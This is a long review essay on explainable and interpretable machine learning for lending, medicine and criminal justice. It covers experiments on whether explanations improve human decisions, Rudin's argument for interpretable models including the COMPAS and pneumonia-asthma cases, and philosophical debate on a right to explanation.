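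Some of this advantage may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave a plain diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

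Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the wrong diagnosis in 30.4 percent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6 percent with the plain format. They did much worse with the list, adopting its first suggestion in 80.0 percent of such cases.

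Reviews of the medical literature find similarly mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations improved their overall ability to accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones.

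### Trust and comprehension

Explanations improve people's opinions of a system more reliably than they improve people's decisions, but their effect on opinions is also inconsistent. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding a language model's written explanations to charts about an AI system's decisions raised both trust and the feeling of understanding. Both measures were participants' own ratings, and a person can feel that she understands a model without being able to predict its output. In the ultrasound study, explanations made clinicians more confident in their own estimates but did not significantly change their trust in the model.

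A loss of trust can be a good result. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* lists ten studies of clinicians' attitudes. Explanations increased trust in four, reduced it in three and had no effect in three. In two of the three studies where trust fell, the explanations accompanied incorrect advice, so the clinicians were right to become more sceptical. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites other studies in which even incorrect explanations increased trust. A hospital that reports higher trust after adding explanations has therefore not shown that its doctors trust the system when they should.

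Understanding a model and making good decisions also don't always go together. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the simple model's weights could predict it better but didn't estimate prices any better. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in an experiment on house prices with 236 participants. It compared ordinary counterfactual explanations with interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature instead of a single value. A range is closer to the limits on an explanation card and should give people a better idea of how the model behaves in general.

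Participants who saw intervals estimated house prices significantly better than those who saw no explanation. They also let the AI decide more often when they had a choice, although this effect disappeared when three of the ten facts about a house were hidden. But they were no better at predicting the AI's estimates for new houses. Röber and colleagues call intervals clearly superior to other explanations, which overstates their results because the differences between types of explanation weren't significant. The AI was generally more accurate than the participants, so the experiment can't show whether intervals would help people reject bad advice.

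### Feedback and first impressions

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations had no significant effect on the performance of people working with AI.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same data and suggest that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. When participants saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the human–AI teams scored 0.31 standard deviations below the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When participants saw both explanations and correct answers, the teams scored 0.30 above that baseline. The second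 figure comes from only 24 results and is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit. None of the studies tested feedback by giving it to some participants and not others. Feedback is also not enough by itself, because Bansal and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't improve their overall accuracy.

A newer meta-analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the teams again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. Persuasion could account for both findings, since people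 who work with a more accurate program do better by agreeing with it more often, whether or not they can recognise its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the result on explanations as exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways too.

The order in which people receive information probably matters too. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) reports that requiring people to form their own judgement before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, which fits the third apartment experiment. A hospital could have doctors record a provisional diagnosis first and later show them which of their diagnoses and the model's were right.

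A bank could also have its loan officers judge applications first, but giving them useful feedback would be much harder. The bank may wait years to learn whether approved borrowers will repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have.

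## Models simple enough to need no separate explanation

Doctors and loan officers need a separate explanation of a model only when it is too complicated to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead. Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University whose group develops such models.

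### Rudin's argument

The argument starts from the claim that a post-hoc explanation can never fully match the model it explains. If it matched in every case, the bank could use it in place of the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether they are among those it gets wrong.

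An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reason. ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them, even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to follow a straight-line formula of that kind, so it may not use race at all except through facts that are correlated with it. (The unequal error rates that ProPublica found don't depend on this formula.)

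This premise is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. A counterfactual such as "You would have been approved with savings of 10 thousand" is a narrower claim, and it can be exactly true even though it leaves out the rest of the function. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that a counterfactual doesn't help anyone combine a score with facts outside the database. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current charge. A judge who can't see the formula may not know this, let alone how far to adjust the score. These are good reasons to prefer a readable model, even when the counterfactual is true.

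The next premise is that simple models often predict as well as complicated ones on structured data, which means tables whose columns people already understand, such as age or income. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Reading the models, correcting the data errors this revealed and retraining brought larger gains, and the most accurate models were simple. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as the black boxes, and her own team won a prize with one.

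The last premise is that a wrong prison sentence or diagnosis matters far more than the extra weeks an analyst might spend on a readable model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field developed for tasks such as online advertising, where mistakes do little harm. Complicated models also give staff more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of the forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With three entries per form, the figure would be about 3 percent.

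Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, and says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. That is one researcher's experience, so her conclusion depends largely on how often interpretable models match black boxes in accuracy.

### Points, rules and curves

A scoring table adds up whole-number points, as SCHUFA's does. Rudin gives one for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years:

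| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A total of s points corresponds to a risk of 1 / (1 + e^(1−s)), which is 26.9 percent for 0 points, 50.0 percent for 1 point and 73.1 percent for 2 points. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none for violating a local ordinance, has 2 points.

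Criminologists have written tables like this by hand since at least 1928. The program RiskSLIM chose this one from data. It assigns each fact a whole number from −10 to 10, searching for the combination that best fits the records, with a penalty for each fact used. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months attempting a similar task by hand.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, in which the first one that applies settles the case. A program called CORELS learned this list from records in Broward County, Florida:

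1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least 1 percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so it uses theorems to discard most of them without testing them. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

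Once a man with three prior offences turns 24, this list no longer predicts that he will be arrested. The age cutoff looks arbitrary, and his lawyer can see that and point it out.

An additive model uses a curve for each feature instead of points:

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … 

Here p is the probability of the outcome, g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added, and each f is a curve a person can read. A doctor reads the contribution of the patient's age off one graph and that of her temperature off another, then adds them. The two-fact loan formula doesn't fit, because savings count for more when income is steady. Adding a term for that pair of facts solves the problem, and a person can still read the term as a coloured grid. But *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many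 facts in combination.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) But a less accurate program that produced readable rules had learned a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

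The records correctly showed that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients. This was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing, and they knew several ways to correct it. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns they might also contain. They chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma.

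Caruana and colleagues later trained additive models on 14,199 patients from that project, with 46 features each, and on a much larger set of hospital readmissions. The AUCs were:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
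| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairwise interactions did best on pneumonia and nearly tied with boosted trees on readmissions. So the choice in the 1990s between a readable model and an accurate one was partly due to the limits of the readable models available then.

The model also rated patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as low risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rules from the 1990s hadn't revealed the problem with chest pain, so a team that fixed only what those rules showed would have missed it. The graph for heart rate also showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The hospitals had entered 0 for every patient whose heart rate they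 considered normal.

A hospital can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Doctors have to estimate the correct value because it can't be learned from the data, in which asthma patients usually got intensive care. Caruana (2022) adds that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care that patients actually get.

Direct queries could have revealed the asthma effect in a neural network too, but other faults might appear only in combinations of features that nobody tries. The graphs of an additive model are the whole model, so someone who reads them all has seen all its faults, though she may not recognise them. The asthma effect stood out because it contradicted what every doctor knows. A false pattern that agreed with medical opinion could easily have gone unnoticed.

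### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin uses the short rule list to argue that courts don't need COMPAS. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares the two on ProPublica's data from Broward County. In each of ten rounds, CORELS learned rules from part of the data and used them to predict two-year reoffending for the rest. On average, the rules were right in 66.5 percent of cases and COMPAS in 66.0 percent. The results varied by almost 2 points between rounds, so the half-point difference is negligible.

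The comparison favors CORELS because it learned from Broward County's own records, while experts designed COMPAS without fitting it to that county. A model that used all 130 facts and trained on the same records might have beaten both. Rudin answers this objection by citing other studies of reoffending, which used several definitions and types of crime and found standard machine learning about as accurate as interpretable models.

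The test also reduced COMPAS to a yes-or-no prediction by counting every score from 5 to 10 as "will reoffend". A judge sees the difference between a 5 and a 10, but the accuracy figure doesn't reflect it. Comparing COMPAS with the scoring table above would be fairer, because the table also gives several levels of risk.

The three rules are as accurate as COMPAS but still not good enough for a courtroom. They are wrong about one person in three. Like COMPAS, they have a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, and they count being a young man against a defendant. The rules are readable, so it is easy to see that age, sex and prior offences produce these results, but the disparity remains. Still, the comparison badly weakens one defence of COMPAS, that accuracy requires a long secret questionnaire.

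### Why an accurate simple model often exists

According to Rudin, three rules can match 130 facts because many datasets allow a huge number of different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a simple one is likely to be among them. The statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity of models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime.

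Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models in a class F whose error on the training data is within θ of the lowest error in the class:

R(θ) = {f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ}

If the best model is wrong 20 percent of the time and θ is 5 points, the Rashomon set contains every model that is wrong at most 25 percent of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to this set.

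Suppose a class has 100,000 models, of which 1 percent are in the Rashomon set and 526 are simple. If the simple models were a random sample of the class, the chance that at least one of them is in the set would be 1 − 0.99⁵²⁶, or more than 99 percent. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models aren't a random sample, so they prove a second result. It requires that every model in the set has a simple model close to it, and that a small change in a model changes its error only a little. Under those conditions, a larger set contains more simple models.

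They then estimated the ratio on 38 public classification datasets. They used decision trees up to seven questions deep as a stand-in for all models, sampled 250,000 trees for each split of the data, and set θ at 5 percentage points. They also trained five common algorithms on each dataset, from logistic regression to boosted trees. Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms' training results were within about 5 points of each other, and the simpler ones also did well on new data.

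A "large" ratio here is around 10⁻³⁷ percent. At that ratio, a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to be likely to include a good one, so the random-sample calculation can't explain the result. Simple models must be far more common among the good ones than they would be by chance. The second theorem provides a possible reason, but its conditions are hard to verify on real data. The remaining evidence is a correlation in 38 tables, and Semenova and colleagues warn that trees of this kind may be a poor stand-in for models of images. A tolerance of 5 points is also generous, since it could mean 5,000 extra mistakes in 100,000 loan decisions.

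Instead of measuring the ratio, a lender can run several different algorithms and compare their performance, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends. If they perform about equally well, that suggests a search for a simple model is worthwhile, although algorithms can also perform similarly when the Rashomon set is small. But if logistic regression is one of the algorithms that did well, the lender already has a fairly simple model.

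*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect large Rashomon ratios in data about people. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on events that no application form records, such as losing a job next year. A complicated model can fit such accidents in the old data, but this doesn't help it predict whether new borrowers will repay. An analyst who tests the model on fresh cases notices the drop in accuracy and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower decision trees. Good models make up a larger share of that class, because as trees grow deeper, bad ones multiply much faster than good ones. Semenova and colleagues prove this last step for decision trees under certain assumptions and observe it in 19 datasets.

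The existence of many equally good models also creates a difficulty for applicants. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) stresses that such models can differ greatly in their fairness and in their predictions for individuals. One readable scorecard might approve an applicant whom another, just as accurate, would refuse. If the bank uses the second, she can follow every step of the calculation that rejected her and still not know why the bank chose that scorecard.

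### Comparisons with newer models

The claim about accuracy is older than Rudin's article. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand from more than 15 years earlier, in which simple models often achieved over 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. It recommends starting with a simple model and moving to a complex one only after measuring the gain.

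Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. For predicting quantities, such as a price, the best were a form of additive model built from small trees and a method that searches for a short formula. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as default, no method was reliably better than the others, and a dataset's characteristics didn't help predict which would do best, so a lender would have to try several. Some of the methods that produce the sparsest models also took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with each other, so they didn't measure what a lender gives up by avoiding black boxes. They cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues, mainly of additive models, as strong evidence against a general trade-off.

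*Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) describes boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, as the usual standard of comparison for models of tabular data. Lenders can now also use tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks, trained in advance, that can make predictions for a new table from its examples without further training.

Estimates of how much tabular foundation models improve on boosted trees vary. *TabTune* (2025) reports a typical gain of 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found gains of typically less than 1 point on four datasets, with much more computing, and on one of them a foundation model did 1.7 points worse. The gap between a foundation model and a scorecard could be larger. If it were 2 points, the scorecard would make 2,000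 more mistakes in 100,000 decisions, some of them refusals of people who would have repaid. Rudin's premise of "no significant difference" therefore still looks reasonable for many tables, but a lender now has to show that it holds for its own data.

Images and text are harder for simple models because a single pixel or word means little by itself. A scoring table for the pixels of an X-ray would give a different total if the patient had stood two centimetres to the left. A scoring table for words would give "missed a payment" and "never missed a payment" almost the same score. People can sometimes convert text into useful columns, as Rudin's team did with repair tickets from New York's power grid, but that takes work and loses detail.

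Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in image analysis and proposes building interpretability into the network. Chen, Li and colleagues built a network that identifies birds by measuring how similar parts of a new picture are to typical parts learned from its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It classifies the bird using a weighted sum of these similarities, so the comparison is part of the actual calculation. Their networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from.

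### Long models, opaque inputs and secret formulas

The bird network shows that one throat resembles another, but an ordinary neural network computes the similarity score, so a person can't tell whether it reflects the colour, the texture or the lighting. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, do something comparable for tables. They changed the last step of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes, and matched the accuracy of existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A refused loan applicant could learn which past borrowers counted most in her case, but not why the network treated them as similar to her.

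Even a three-line rule list is partly opaque if one of its inputs is a score from another company or a language model's rating of a CV, because people can follow the rule but can't see how that input was produced. A claim that a model is interpretable should therefore cover every step from the applicant's file to the decision.

Length is a problem even when every input is clear. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and Caruana and colleagues would show users all of them as a scrollable list of graphs with notes. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven things at once. She mentions older methods that might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. Penalties for size, like the one in CORELS, help keep models short. A long rule list can still give a short reason in a particular case, because only the rules up to the first match matter. But even a short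 model doesn't always improve its readers' judgement, as the apartment experiments showed.

A simple model can also stay secret. Rudin says that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be interpretable if its owner published it. A company may even have more reason to keep a simple model secret, since it can't easily charge courts for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin sees no way to solve this without policy. One of her proposals would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Developers of such models could receive a single payment and release them to the public.

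Her weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurately interpretable models do the same job. This is more practical, because a regulator wouldn't have to define "equally well" in advance. It could compare the figures and ask whether the extra accuracy justifies a model that nobody can understand. The organisation would have an incentive to build a poor interpretable model for the comparison, so outsiders would need enough access to the data to try to build a better one.

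## Why an explanation is owed, and whether machines owe more than people

Whether a little extra accuracy justifies using a model nobody can understand depends on what people lose without an explanation. Philosophers have defended the claim to an explanation on three grounds: people need to act for themselves, the public has a right to check those in power, and people need to be able to get wrong decisions overturned. Each ground requires different information, but none requires disclosing the whole calculation.

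### Informed self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases this right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the abilities to influence rules, adapt to them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. In Kafka's *The Trial*, the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge, so he has none of these abilities. Vredenburgh sees a similar problem in Washington, D.C., which in 2009 began to rate its teachers with a complex, proprietary model and used the results in deciding whom to dismiss. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify a measure it couldn't explain.

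Rights restrict what other people may do, so not every interest creates one. Vredenburgh requires that the interest be weighty, widespread and under threat, that the right protect it better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burden the right places on others. She also limits the claim to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that control important goods. That covers banks, which most people need, but not chess clubs.

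To influence or challenge a rule, a person needs to know what it is and the main reasons for it. To adapt to it, she needs to know what generally causes the outcome the institution cares about. A loan applicant, for example, needs to know what helps people repay, rather than what only raises their scores, such as borrowing money from a brother for a week.

Vredenburgh thinks a general description of the rules is usually enough. Her example is an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments. It estimated each person's fortnightly income by spreading her annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The program assigns her $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no income and was entitled to benefits, so it may demand money she doesn't owe. Everyone with seasonal work can see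 the mistake from a one-sentence description of the method, without tracing an individual calculation.

This works because the program followed a simple rule. For complex models, Vredenburgh relies partly on simpler models that imitate them, and she considers such explanations possible and easy to produce. That is too optimistic because, as Rudin objects, an imitation is bound to be wrong about some applicants. Vredenburgh's argument is a better case for requiring a readable rule than for accepting an approximate description of an unreadable one.

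Vredenburgh also considers whether evidence of wrongdoing could replace an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for in 2012 and 2013, and got none of them. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have complained, because they wouldn't know what the score was meant to measure or whether it did. She thinks decision-makers should state why they consider such a measure appropriate, and she proposes free experts to help people use that information.

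### Legitimate authority

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) starts from power instead of the individual's interests. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Those who use power to set and enforce an institution's rules are governing. Even if their aims are good, people can still ask whether they follow proper procedures and whether they have the right to decide. Under Lazar's publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out both, so those in power must be able to explain how they decide.

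One argument for the requirement compares authorising someone to govern with giving consent. Lazar imagines a town that secretly uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The computer may have chosen him, but no one, including him, can show that it did. Lazar concludes that the town tried and failed to give the constables authority.

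On Lazar's view, institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person they decide about. If an office reaches a sound decision by an improper procedure, that person may have no complaint about the result, but the public can still complain about the procedure. An institution must be able to explain its decision system when the public asks, but it needn't send an explanation to everyone it decides about. So it could meet Lazar's requirement while a refused applicant still didn't know what to change.

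The argument applies most clearly to courts and welfare offices. One bank among dozens has power over an applicant, but it doesn't obviously govern her. A credit agency whose scores most lenders use comes closer to governing her.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among people subject to power that those who hold it use it rightfully. Abiri cites research in which people were more willing to accept unfavourable decisions when authorities gave understandable reasons. Opacity can therefore undermine a system's legitimacy even if all its decisions are accurate. Where an institution can't explain each decision, Abiri recommends published principles for the whole system, short letters giving reasons when the stakes are high, and a reliable way to have decisions reviewed.

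These suggestions are practical, but acceptance is a risky goal because a plausible false letter might produce as much of it as a true one. Lazar avoids this problem by requiring justified understanding, not just the feeling of having understood.

### Getting a decision overturned

To contest a refusal, an applicant needs evidence that would oblige the lender to reverse it. Freiesleben and colleagues define two ways a refusal can be mistaken. It is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if her true probability of repayment, given the facts the lender considers, is above the lender's threshold. The second definition is useful because nobody can observe on the day of the refusal whether she would have repaid.

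The usual explanations don't establish either kind of mistake. Suppose the bank whose model counts savings only between 14 and 16 thousand refuses an applicant with a steady income and savings of 17 thousand, and truthfully tells her that it would have approved her with 15 thousand. If extra savings never make a borrower riskier, at least one of these two decisions must be wrong. But the bank can reply that the mistake is approving people with 15 thousand. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for several explanation methods. Most models make some errors, and even when a person's common sense is correct, an explanation that conflicts with it shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case.

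A false entry is much better evidence against the refusal. If the bank corrects the entry and the model then approves her, the bank can't stand by the refusal without doubting its own model.

She may instead have a fact that the model doesn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if predictions are optimal, using more evidence does not increase the number of wrong decisions on average. But the bank seldom has a model that includes the new fact, so she has to argue for its importance herself, and she and the bank often end up negotiating.

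The third kind of evidence is disagreement among models that the lender had equally good reason to choose. Suppose there are 100 such models, of which 70 would refuse her and 30 would approve. A lender that picks one at random has a 30 percent chance of getting her case wrong if refusal is correct, and a 70 percent chance if approval is correct. The chance of error is therefore at least 30 percent, which is the lower bound that Freiesleben and colleagues prove.

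That figure describes the process of choosing a model, not the refusal she received. If refusing her was correct, the model made no mistake, however many other models disagreed. Their disagreement is a good reason for a person to look at her file again, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision than a false entry in the file would be.

An applicant can use all this evidence to hold the lender to its own standards, but it doesn't help her if she thinks those standards are wrong, for instance because the bank shouldn't consider her age. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but they don't develop those grounds.

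### Whether tested reliability is enough

Some writers on medicine hold that accuracy alone can't justify trust in a program, and that the program or the expert using it must also justify each recommendation by causal knowledge and the principles of the field. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London describes this view and argues against it. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors use these drugs because experience and trials have shown that they work. Rejecting a diagnostic program that has passed suitable tests because nobody can explain it could harm patients for the sake of an understanding that medicine often lacks.

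Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if programs become more accurate and reliable than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to follow them.

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues more broadly that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and that they can often achieve this in other ways. For instance, an employer who doesn't understand the model at all can detect discrimination by testing it with paired CVs. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists.

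The comparison with drugs works only if the tests of a program resemble the tests of a drug. A clinical trial gives a drug to some patients and not to others, and compares what happens to them. A model's accuracy on old records doesn't measure what happens when a hospital acts on its predictions. The pneumonia model's finding about asthma, for example, was accurate but would have been dangerous to act on. London would restrict programs to tasks for which researchers have validated them, a stricter condition than a good accuracy score.

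Knowing a system's average reliability also doesn't let a person check the decision in her own case. If a lending model is right in 95 percent of cases, an applicant can't tell whether she is among the other 5 percent. The error rate may also be much higher than average for people like her. The bank can publish separate figures for smaller groups, but eventually each group has too few people for a reliable estimate. And she can't learn from any error rate that the bank recorded her savings incorrectly.

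A patient who takes lithium can report whether her mood has improved, and her doctor can change the dose or the drug. Lending lacks this safeguard, because an applicant who is refused a loan never gets to show that she would have repaid it.

Patients also have preferences. Bjerring and Busch contrast black-box medicine with the ideal of doctor and patient deciding together using shared information. If a program recommends surgery because the patient is predicted to live longer, a patient who cares more about avoiding months in hospital needs to know the reason. The doctor may only need to state the program's aim and the expected results of each treatment, not how it made its calculations.

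*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies to critics who call the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice". Clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and a program they refuse to use doesn't help patients. This gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, but it doesn't show that understanding a system improves care. The experiments with doctors found little sign that explanations help them notice a program's mistakes.

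London and Krishnan are right that a general demand for interpretability is too broad. A hospital deciding whether to buy a program would learn more from a good trial than from an explanation of each output. A loan applicant who suspects a false entry needs to see her file, not a description of several hundred decision trees. But starting from the aim, as Krishnan advises, also shows where tests fall short. An applicant who wants to know which fact led to her rejection can't learn that from an error rate.

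### The double standard

People often can't explain their decisions either. In an experiment described by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it. Across their experiments, Nisbett and Wilson found that people's accounts of their own behaviour resembled the guesses of outsiders who knew only the situation. Both groups seemed to rely on common ideas about what makes people choose things.

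Zerilli and colleagues (2019) use evidence of this kind to argue that people apply a double standard when they require more transparency from machines than from each other. They think it would be enough for a machine to give the sort of reasons people give. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes another experiment that supporters of this argument cite. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

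Peters replies that giving a reason also commits the person who gives it. A manager who says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience can expect criticism if she hires someone with less experience next week. To avoid this, she may start giving experience the weight she claimed it had, so that a reason that was false of the first decision becomes true of later ones. Post-hoc explanation programs such as LIME do not change the models they describe, so identifying savings as the decisive factor in one decision does not affect how the model weighs savings in later ones.

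In follow-up experiments that Peters cites, participants who had defended the wrong photograph tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. People who had defended a political opinion that wasn't theirs still leaned towards it a week later. These results show that people stick to a position after arguing for it, but Peters's argument needs further evidence that the reasons they gave began to determine their decisions. Peters also takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people usually act consistently with their stated reasons. In lending, though, complaints might be rare because applicants never see each other's files.

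Even if Peters is right, the benefit comes too late for the person who was given the false reason. Suppose a loan officer refuses Anna because of her age but sincerely believes her short employment history was the reason. He may then become stricter about employment history with everyone. His decisions become easier to predict, but Anna is no better off, and older applicants may now be refused for a short employment history as well as for their age.

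Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than machine decisions, and compares a single person with a single system. Maclure, whose objection Peters mentions, looks at institutions instead. Judges work under legal norms and other people's scrutiny, which can make up for their limited knowledge of their own minds. A judge writes down her reasons, and a higher court can decide whether they support the verdict without knowing what she was thinking. Similarly, if a bank announces that a steady income and savings of 10 thousand are enough, it can treat any refusal that breaks this rule as a mistake, whether a clerk or a model made it.

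Machines are also easier to test than people in one respect. A researcher can give a model the same CV under a thousand different names, but a manager would soon notice the repetition. Opacity alone is therefore a poor reason to demand more of machines than of people.

A better reason to ask more of machines is the scale on which they operate. Lazar observes that an individual could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts, but the head of the company behind COMPAS can do so by telling its engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. A prejudiced loan officer harms the customers of one branch, who can apply elsewhere, but if most lenders use the same faulty score, applying elsewhere is unlikely to help. Applicants can reasonably expect the same kind of reasons from a person and a machine, but a system that decides about millions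 of people should have to pass more tests.

### Explained but not justified

Explaining how an output arose doesn't establish that the decision was acceptable. Górski relates this to a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the case for accepting it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but she isn't expected to report which of her neurons fired. She also can't justify a ruling merely by saying that an expert recommended it, and Górski thinks a bank that buys its scores from an agency shouldn't justify a decision merely by citing the score.

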